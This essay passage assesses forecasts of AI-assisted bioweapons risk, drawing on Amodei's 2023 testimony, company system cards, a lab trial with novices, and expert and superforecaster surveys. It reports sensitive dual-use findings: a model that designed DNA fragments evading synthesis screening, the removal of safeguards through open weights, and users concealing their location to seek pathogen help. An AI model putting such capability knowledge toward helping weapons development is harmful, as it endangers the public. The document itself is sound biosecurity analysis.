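Such a claim can be true for decades without an attack, so it isn't a forecast. Casagrande's demonstration was also weaker evidence than it looked, because he is a trained scientist and the difficult part may be assembling everything properly.

Companies mostly make the last two kinds of claim in the table, probably because they have to decide before each release how much protection a new model needs. That decision depends on what the model can do, and a predicted date for an attack would be little help in making it.

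### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei based his 2023 forecast on a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity specialists. He told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require expert knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that this helps keep people safe. AI models at the time could supply some of this knowledge, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from them, he saw a substantial risk that the models he expected in two to three years would supply all of it, "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks".

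Amodei's forecast has a fairly clear deadline, between 25 July 2025 and 25 July 2026. He predicted that AI models would by then be able to supply every missing step, which would enable more people to carry out attacks, but he did not predict an attack. Three years without one therefore don't count against him, and an attack by a trained insider like Bruce Ivins, working without AI, would not have counted in his favour.

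The probability is the vaguest part. "Substantial risk" isn't on Sherman Kent's scale or either government's, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean 10% or 50%.

Amodei (2023) worded the forecast more carefully in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He wrote that more people could have the "technical capability" for a large attack if "appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out both phrases when he spoke. Graham similarly dropped the condition from the Graham-Talent forecast when he summarised it for the radio.

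### The version in the newspapers

The forecast began to change before Amodei spoke. Blumenthal had read the written testimony, and in his opening remarks he said that "a number of you" had put the timeline at two years. He used the shorter of Amodei's two periods, and he spoke of dangers that people would "see", whereas Amodei had forecast a capability.

The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, a reprint of a *Washington Post* story, reported a prediction that in two to three years malicious actors "could use AI to help develop bioweapons". The wording is still tentative, but the prediction is now about people making weapons. The Washington Times (2023) opened with a warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons", but later reported the "substantial risk" correctly. Fox News stayed closest to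 the testimony, writing that AI "could be just a few years away" from giving bad actors the capacity for such attacks. None of the three mentioned the condition about guardrails.

Scoring Amodei's forecast requires finding out what the models could do. The forecast that many new groups would have bioweapons came from the *Washington Times* opening. A reader who remembered only that opening would have looked for such groups in July 2026, found none, and concluded that Amodei had been wrong.

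### Evidence from the companies

Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to add protections once a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reaches a set threshold. According to Anthropic's full account of the May 2025 decision, a model reaches that threshold if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons.

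Early in 2025 Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was below the threshold. Claude Opus 4, released that May, did clearly better on some of the relevant tests, and Anthropic later said it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help such people. The company added classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous material, and tightened its security against theft of the model, though it had not established that Opus 4 needed these measures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar decision in July 2025 for its ChatGPT agent and also acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give such help.

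Within two years of the testimony, two leading companies were treating their best models as possibly able to give a beginner serious help. This is consistent with Amodei's forecast but weaker than what he predicted, because a model can help significantly and still leave out an essential step.

By 2026 Anthropic was somewhat more confident about what its models could do. On 9 June, about six weeks before the forecast's final deadline, it published its *System Card* (2026) on the abilities and risks of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic again treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons, and wrote that without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is a firmer claim than "cannot rule out", but it is about well-resourced groups, whereas Amodei had beginners in mind.

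A later system card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, came out on 1 September, five weeks after the deadline. It is still useful for scoring the forecast, because biologists who had tried both versions rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than the June model. The main findings on biology and chemistry point in different directions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two long virology exercises, with 0.80 as the mark of notable ability | 0.81 and 0.87 |
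| Designing DNA fragments that evade gene companies' screening and assemble into a virus, for ten pathogens | All criteria met for one |
| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | Median of 2: it saves an expert meaningful time |
| Three chemistry experts' ratings on the same scale | Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist; one gave it 0 |
| Anthropic's own science fellows try to design a new or enhanced agent | Plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps |

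The fellows had a harder task than copying a known weapon, so their failure doesn't settle whether a beginner could copy one. The model's errors are more relevant to that question. The testers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for doses and yields that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while those who didn't, who by definition include beginners, carried them forward.

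Anthropic stated the result more confidently in the document's summary than in its detailed chapter. In the summary, it judged that the model "has" the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. In the chapter, it wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as if they did. A journalist who read only the summary would, in good faith, report a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

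Anthropic is also judging its own chief executive's forecast. Sceptics pointed out at the time of the hearing that exaggerating AI's power can help companies sell it. The classifiers are some evidence against that explanation, because a company that wanted only to sound impressive could have issued the warning without paying for them. Amodei put their cost at close to 5% of the total expense of running some models, and they can also block legitimate questions.

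### A trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on the other side is a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and gave them all four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

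The participants then spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included useless ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling two loops of DNA, and producing a virus. Together these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was a harmless one that makes cells glow green. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

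| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. The gap on the cell task fell just short of significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Those with AI also finished the cell task about six days sooner.

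Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The nine finishers do, however, provide some evidence about how large the effect was. If AI made no difference, each was about equally likely to come from either group, and the chance that exactly four of the nine had used AI is

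126 × (1/2)⁹ ≈ 0.25

where 126 is the number of ways to choose four people from nine. If AI doubled the success rate, each finisher had a two-thirds chance of coming from the AI group, and the same result has a probability of about 0.10. If AI tripled the success rate, it is about 0.04. The likelihood ratio in favour of no effect is therefore 2.4 to 1 against a doubling and about 6 to 1 against a tripling.

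Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial, including using a pipette and measuring genetic material, to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that AI helps beginners get started and go further even if few of them finish.

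The chat records show why so few finished. The models gave good step-by-step advice on growing cells, but they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners couldn't spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to think the models were helping less, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

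The trial's work was easier than a real weapons project in that participants had an equipped laboratory, didn't have to buy anything suspicious, and never had to join the steps together. It was harder in that they couldn't study at home, ask anyone for help, or continue after eight weeks. People who used the models more did not do better, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, so better-trained users might have got more out of the models.

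The age of the models matters most for Amodei's forecast. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. The participants were about halfway through the trial two years after Amodei's testimony. Their results are therefore good evidence that the capability had not arrived at the early end of his window, but little evidence about the much stronger models of July 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

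### Scoring the 2023 forecast

Amodei's condition makes a forecast easier to check than the commission's "unless the world community acts" does. A developer can switch off a model's safeguards and test what it can do without them. Hong and colleagues did this, and Anthropic used a version of its model with the safeguards removed. These tests are relevant even though some companies did put guardrails in place, which a defender could say means the forecast no longer applies. No similar test can show what would have happened if the uranium had stayed in Ukraine.

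The result depends on how much the models had to be able to do:

| Reading of the forecast | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI supplies some steps that Google can't | Already partly so when Amodei spoke | True, but trivially |
| Developers can't exclude serious help to people with basic scientific training | Anthropic from May 2025, OpenAI from July 2025 | True |
| AI supplies every missing step | No gain in completion in the 2025 trial; gaps and errors in the 2026 tests | Not shown |

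Amodei said "all the missing pieces", so the fairest reading of his forecast is the strictest one. On the public evidence, AI had not clearly reached that capability by July 2026, though nobody has published a trial of that summer's models that could rule it out. He deserves credit for expecting AI's help with biology to grow from patchy to serious within three years, which it did, at least in the judgement of the companies that had to pay for the safeguards.

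He also said only that there was a "substantial risk", so the absence of the full capability doesn't show that he was wrong. A forecast of 30% would have a Brier score of 0.09 if the capability had not arrived and 0.49 if it had. For a forecast of 60%, the scores would be 0.36 and 0.16. If he had given a number in 2023, people could have scored him at least provisionally, and he could not say later that he had meant a different one.

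### "We cannot rule it out"

Years without an attack can't refute "not if but when", for the reason Popper gave. Anthropic's statement about Opus 4, "we cannot rule out that the model gives serious help", is similarly hard to refute with trials that find no such help. A defender can always say that the participants asked the wrong questions, that eight weeks was too short, or that a newer model would have done better. Each of these objections to the 2025 trial is reasonable, but together they could be raised against any trial.

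The phrase also covers a wide range of probabilities. A company can't rule out that its model passes the threshold whether it thinks the chance is 2% or 90%. A biosecurity official deciding how urgently to act would want to know which.

Anthropic wrote that clearly excluding the danger was not possible for Opus 4 "in the way it was for every previous model". This change from "can" to "cannot" gave information about a named model on a known date, and it triggered a specific action. "Not if but when", by contrast, was equally true every year and didn't commit anyone to doing anything.

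The companies also have a good reason not to wait until they are sure. Under the policy Anthropic described in May 2025, the stricter protections apply if a model has reached the threshold or if the company has not yet shown that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic added that acting early let it develop and test the protections "before we needed them".

The timing of the Hong trial supports this argument. The participants finished in August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5. If the company had waited for the results before protecting Opus 4, the model would have been in public use without that protection for nine months. Had the trial found a large effect, the proof would have come too late for that model and at least one successor. An actual attack would also provide proof, but waiting for one would put lives at risk.

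Even when a developer adds protections as a precaution, it should eventually determine whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic called its decision provisional and wrote that it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. More than fifteen months later, it was still treating its models "conservatively" and still found the question difficult. One reason is that, as its September 2026 system card explained, Anthropic may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the necessary protections are in place. This is a sensible use of its staff, but it gives the people best able to settle the question less reason to do so.

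The same uncertainty now applies to a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon and well-funded teams. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 didn't cross it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September decision, observed that most of the case for placing the model below this threshold depended on exercises in which human testers found its judgement and ideas inadequate. A few experts' impressions can change quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic could make its claim easier to check by announcing in advance which result in which trial would lead it to say that a model had or had not crossed the threshold.

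### What Amodei says now

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei made a stronger claim about capability than in 2023. He wrote that language models were approaching, or might already have reached, the knowledge needed to make and release a biological weapon from start to finish. He reported that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

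The laboratory trial, published the following month, tested models from the same period. Its estimate of 1.4 is lower, but the range that Hong and colleagues gave includes a doubling, though not a tripling. The two sets of figures may also measure different things. Most earlier studies tested how well people could plan or find information, and a model that triples someone's score on a written plan may help much less with hands-on laboratory work.

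Amodei also wrote about attacks themselves, which he had not forecast in 2023. He argued that ability and motive rarely occur in the same person. Someone capable of releasing a plague has probably spent years training in molecular biology and has a career to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill and discipline. AI could give the loner the skill. He expected that one of the many people who might then be both willing and able would sooner or later act.

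Amodei thought the best objection was that such people might still not choose biology. The work would take months, the attacker might catch the disease, and it doesn't fit the military fantasies that many violent people have. But he called this "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and an extremely rare one "only has to materialize once". David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, similarly said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, because "They're busy." Pinker had relied on a similar idea in his bet with Rees.

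That last step uses the same reasoning as "not if but when", and it also leaves out how likely an attack is in any given year. Suppose that AI gives 10,000 malicious people the means to kill millions. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year, the annual probability of an attack is about 1%, and the median wait is 69 years. If each has a chance of one in 10,000, the annual probability is 63%. "Sooner or later" is true in both cases, but only the second would justify treating the threat as the most urgent problem in the world.

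Some evidence about motive is beginning to appear. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users had hidden their countries while asking Claude for help making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. These users weren't necessarily planning attacks, and they may have had other reasons for hiding their locations. But it would be useful to track from year to year how many such users there are and how far they get.

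Amodei wrote that he would bet against an attack happening as soon as the means became widely available, but that over "a few years of time" he saw "a serious risk of a major attack", perhaps with millions of casualties. He gave no probability, and the few years have no clear starting point because nobody has defined when the means count as widely available. This forecast addresses the feared event more directly than his testimony did, but it is harder to score.

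His dates for AI's general abilities are clearer. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he strongly believed that within a year or two the world would face "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning AI with Nobel-level ability in many fields. The forecast period ends in January 2028.

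## Warnings about AI and biological weapons: the numerical forecasts

Amodei attached no number to the "serious risk" he saw in January 2026. The most detailed numerical forecasts come from a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with Philip Tetlock. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people.

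Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They answered between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME's *Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely* (2025).

The median expert put the chance at 0.3%. The experts then said how their estimate would change if AI had each of thirteen abilities by early 2026. If AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the median rose fivefold, to 1.5%. Some of the other abilities raised it by about as much. The institute's summary describes the generalists' results as similar, but on the virology test their median less than doubled, from 0.38% to 0.7%.

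In form, this is a great improvement on the Graham-Talent commission's sentence.

| | The commission, 2008 | Williams and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Terrorists use a weapon of mass destruction, on any scale | People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 |
| Period | To the end of 2013 | The year 2028 |
| Probability | "More likely than not" | 0.3%, or 1.5% if the condition is met |
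| Condition | The world fails to act "decisively" | AI matches a top team on a named test by early 2026 |

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. Their median forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments also required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, and AI companies made their safeguards harder to evade and kept their models' weights private. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can remove its safeguards. Several developers publish their models' weights, so not all of these measures are in place.

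An official can use these figures to estimate how many lives would be saved by reducing the risk. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, cutting its annual probability from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average.

### Telling 0.3% from 1.5%

Suppose that one forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% every year and another puts it at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% on the lower estimate and 86% on the higher one, so ten quiet years favour the lower estimate by only

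(0.997 / 0.985)¹⁰ ≈ 1.13

to 1. Someone who thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would end the decade 53% confident in the lower estimate.

Each quiet year multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 1.012, so reaching 10 to 1 would take about 190 quiet years. For small probabilities, the number of years is roughly 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) divided by the difference between the two annual probabilities, which is 0.012 here. The number is large even though one estimate is five times the other, because it depends on the difference between them and not on their ratio.

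| Annual probabilities compared | Likelihood ratio after ten quiet years | Quiet years needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% and 1% (the commission and a sceptic) | 3.6 | 18 |
| 1.5% and 0.3% | 1.13 | 190 |
| 0.3% and 0.03% | 1.03 | 850 |

An epidemic would be far more informative than a year without one. It would favour the 1.5% estimate over the 0.3% estimate by 5 to 1, enough to cancel about 130 years without an epidemic. But an epidemic in 2028 wouldn't prove the 0.3% forecast wrong, since events that unlikely sometimes happen.

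A precise forecast of a rare event can be almost as hard to refute by waiting as "not if but when". The commission's forecast was vague, but it implied a high enough risk that two decades without the event count against it. The experts of 2025 gave a far better-defined forecast, but they put the risk so low that nobody alive today will see enough uneventful years to refute it.

The event also covers more than terrorism. When the institute later asked a similar question, it counted accidental releases as human-caused, which raises the same difficulty that Rees and Pinker had with Covid-19. Including accidents also makes 0.3% look rather low. An influenza strain that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977, and many virologists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Estimates of the deaths run to several hundred thousand. One such epidemic in about fifty years is a rate of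 2% a year, though a forecaster may reasonably think laboratories have since become safer or doubt that the 1977 outbreak should count.

### The test that AI passed five years early

The experts also forecast when AI would acquire each ability. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then measured how well virologists did and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

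The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and failed experiments, problems that virologists usually learn to solve at the bench. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the experts' accuracy at 21.1% on the questions that don't need images. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, found that o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on this part of the test. Williams and colleagues had compared o3 with the best of five teams of virologists, a higher standard than the average expert.

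The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so the Beam report treats it as a measure of knowledge relevant to misuse, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. A model that can explain why a cell culture died may still be unable to help a beginner grow one successfully.

The forecasters were clearly wrong about the speed of AI. Whether they were also wrong about the risk is harder to say. Their baseline of 0.3% was an average over futures in which AI passed the test by early 2026 and futures in which it didn't. Suppose that a forecaster gave AI a 5% chance of passing in time, and put the risk at 1.5% if it did and 0.24% if it didn't. Then

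0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% ≈ 0.3%

She should raise her estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% if she learns only that AI has passed. TIME reasoned roughly this way when it reported that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. But the experts had compared two possible versions of 2028, not two different years.

She also has a good reason not to go all the way to 1.5%. Someone who expects AI to pass the test in the 2030s probably imagines a model that is better at everything, including guiding a beginner through real experiments. If a much earlier model passes, that may be partly because the test was easier for AI than she thought, and a pass would then be weaker evidence that a model can give such guidance.

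### What a second panel thought

A later survey supports this more cautious reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some time after August 2025, when AI had already passed the virology test. The panel's median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. This was a different panel with a different mix of people, but if forecasters had generally accepted that passing the test meant a risk of 1.5%, its median should have been well above 0.3%.

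Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial with 153 beginners before its results were known. The main question was how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | 6.6% | 5.2% |

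The panel expected AI to more than double the success rate in the laboratory, but AI made no significant difference. Another group of forecasters had made the opposite error, underestimating AI on a written test. One of the models in the trial was o3, which had matched the virologists in April.

The superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages, though the ranking may be luck because the groups were so small. The virologists were furthest off, apparently because they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. But the warnings are about how much AI adds, which the virologists estimated rather well. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters.

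Three months later, 65 members of the panel answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. This was a small change, given that the trial had surprised most of them. Perhaps they thought that beginners were never the main danger, or that the models of 2028 would be much better than those of 2025.

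The panel's forecasts also varied widely around the median. In the first round, a quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. These estimates differ by a factor of at least 200, yet ten years without the event would favour 0.005% over 1% by only about 1.1 to 1. Seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts narrowed the range considerably, although people can also converge by copying each other.

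### The 2022 tournament

The institute had asked about biological risks earlier, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 and ended the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that, before 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, while the median biorisk expert gave 3%.

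The 3% deserves little weight, because only seven biorisk experts answered that final survey, down from fourteen at the start, and the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. The organisers also kept this question out of the debates and asked for no written reasons, to avoid prompting dangerous ideas, so readers can't examine the arguments behind the forecast.

The tournament's forecasts of smaller attacks are easier to check.

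| Events expected by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| A non-state attacker kills at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon | 1 | 2 |
| A non-state attacker kills at least 100,000 | 0.038 | 0 |
| A laboratory escape kills at least 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.5 |

No terrorist has killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon, so the top row implies a sharp break with the past. If such attacks occur independently, someone who expects two should give a 14% chance of seeing none. Someone who expects one should give 37%, and a sceptic who expects 0.05 should give 95%. If none has occurred by the end of 2050, the likelihood ratio will be about 7 to 1 in favour of the sceptic over the biorisk experts. This test takes 28 years, which is slow but much faster than 190.

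The biorisk experts gave a higher chance of catastrophe than the superforecasters did, but, oddly, their median forecast for the number of attacks killing 100,000 people was zero. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have been thinking of a danger the questions left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. They may also have expected the danger to come after 2050.

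To handle disputed laboratory escapes, the organisers would have a panel of experts judge each outbreak. If the panel gave a 30% chance that the pathogen came from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event. Rees and Pinker could have split their $400 this way, without waiting for health agencies to decide where the pathogen came from.

### Righetti's lone wolves

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) built an estimate from separate steps, whereas the surveys collected people's overall judgements. Luca Righetti, who works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, considered only "lone wolf" attacks, in which one person or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic.

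He estimated how many people could make the virus without being caught, how many of them would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic. He then changed the inputs to represent an AI that coaches people in laboratory work and planning. To meet his definition, the AI must enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, as shown in a randomised trial, and must produce attack plans that a panel of experts judges "satisfactory".

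| | Without such an AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Annual probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that probability | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newcomers have less training and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. He estimates that about one in three million laboratory biologists with doctorates would try each year. There is hardly any evidence for such an estimate, because no trial can measure how many people would want to kill strangers with a virus. The other inputs are uncertain too, but a trial can measure how many graduates succeed in a laboratory.

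Separating the steps does give people more to look for. If one attempt in five becomes an epidemic, the annual chance of a serious attempt in the model is about 0.75% without the AI and 5% with it. It would take about 270 years without an epidemic to favor an annual epidemic risk of 0.15% over one of 1.0% by 10 to 1. If the public would hear of attempts, it would take only about 53 years without one, but that is still far too long for anyone deciding on safeguards now.

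Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave medians of 0.1% without the AI and 0.6% with it, close to Righetti's own estimates. The 2022 superforecasters' estimate was also close, at 0.038 attacks by 2050, or about 0.14% a year.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Righetti was the second author of the 2025 survey. Its lead author, Bridget Williams, also wrote up the 2022 results and helped with the survey of Righetti's reviewers. Those reviewers supplied their own numbers but kept his sequence of steps. Both studies also treat a non-expert's ability to make influenza as the main sign of danger. If the hard part is something else, such as spreading the virus or choosing one that would cause an epidemic, they could both be wrong in the same direction. Everyone was also estimating the risk of an event that has never happened, based on the same few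 failed programmes.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop report from September 2026, leaves open whether superforecasters can judge how far a model's ability on a test translates into real help with a particular step in an attack. The report uses cyberattacks as its example, but forecasts about biological weapons require the same judgment.

### Forecasts that will come due

Some forecasts are less carefully framed than those in the 2025 study. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 on 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from "weapons and cyberattacks" by late 2030 at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to prevent it.

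The category covers malware, autonomous weapons and explosives as well as biological weapons. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. A computer virus that caused more than $100 billion in losses could therefore fulfil the forecast without hurting anybody. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the preventive efforts short, and they acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies. The survey was meant to rank risks and may do that well enough, but as a forecast it has much the same faults as the commission's sentence.

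Two public forecasting websites have narrower questions that close at the end of 2029. Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) stood at 25% in October 2025, with 160 forecasters. If the answer turns out to be no, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.06, and a sceptic who said 1% will have given the correct answer about 1.3 times as high a probability (99% rather than 75%).

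The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) asks whether an engineered organism will cause widespread disease in people, animals or crops, by accident or on purpose. Around the end of 2025, the consensus forecast was 7%, according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, or about 1.8% a year over the four years then left. That is higher than the 0.3% in the institute's surveys, but the question also covers diseases that infect only animals or crops.

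The rules exclude Covid-19 and any organism that already exists in the same form outside laboratories. To count an outbreak, the organisers need a credible admission from whoever was responsible, or at least two declarations from a list of sources, backed by broad scientific agreement. If the evidence is unclear and neither is made, the forecast resolves as "no", as it did in the bet between Rees and Pinker.

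| Forecast | Due | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people (Metaculus) | End of 2029 | 25% |
| An engineered organism causes a major outbreak (RAND) | End of 2029 | 7% |
| AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause a catastrophe (Saeri and colleagues) | Late 2030 | 21% |
| People cause an epidemic that kills over 100,000 (Williams and colleagues) | End of 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes the virology test |

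The RAND Forecasting Initiative has also opened questions that don't depend on an attack. One asks how many new researchers with advanced skills will enter virology, as part of an effort to estimate how many people could cause a pandemic. Righetti's model requires this number as an input, and people can count graduates every year.

Repeating the trial with beginners would be quicker still. After learning the 2025 results, Parry's panel predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the same trial were run with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. If 5 of 77 people in that group succeeded with 2026 models, the result would be about 9,000 times as likely under a true rate of 7% as under one of 25%, which is nearly four times the rate for beginners without AI in 2025. The trial lasts eight weeks, whereas it would take about 750 quiet years to distinguish an annual risk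 of 0.3% from one of 1.5% as firmly.

Such a trial measures skill, so forecasters still have to judge how that skill affects the risk of an outbreak. The panel has said that its median forecast for 2028 would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without.
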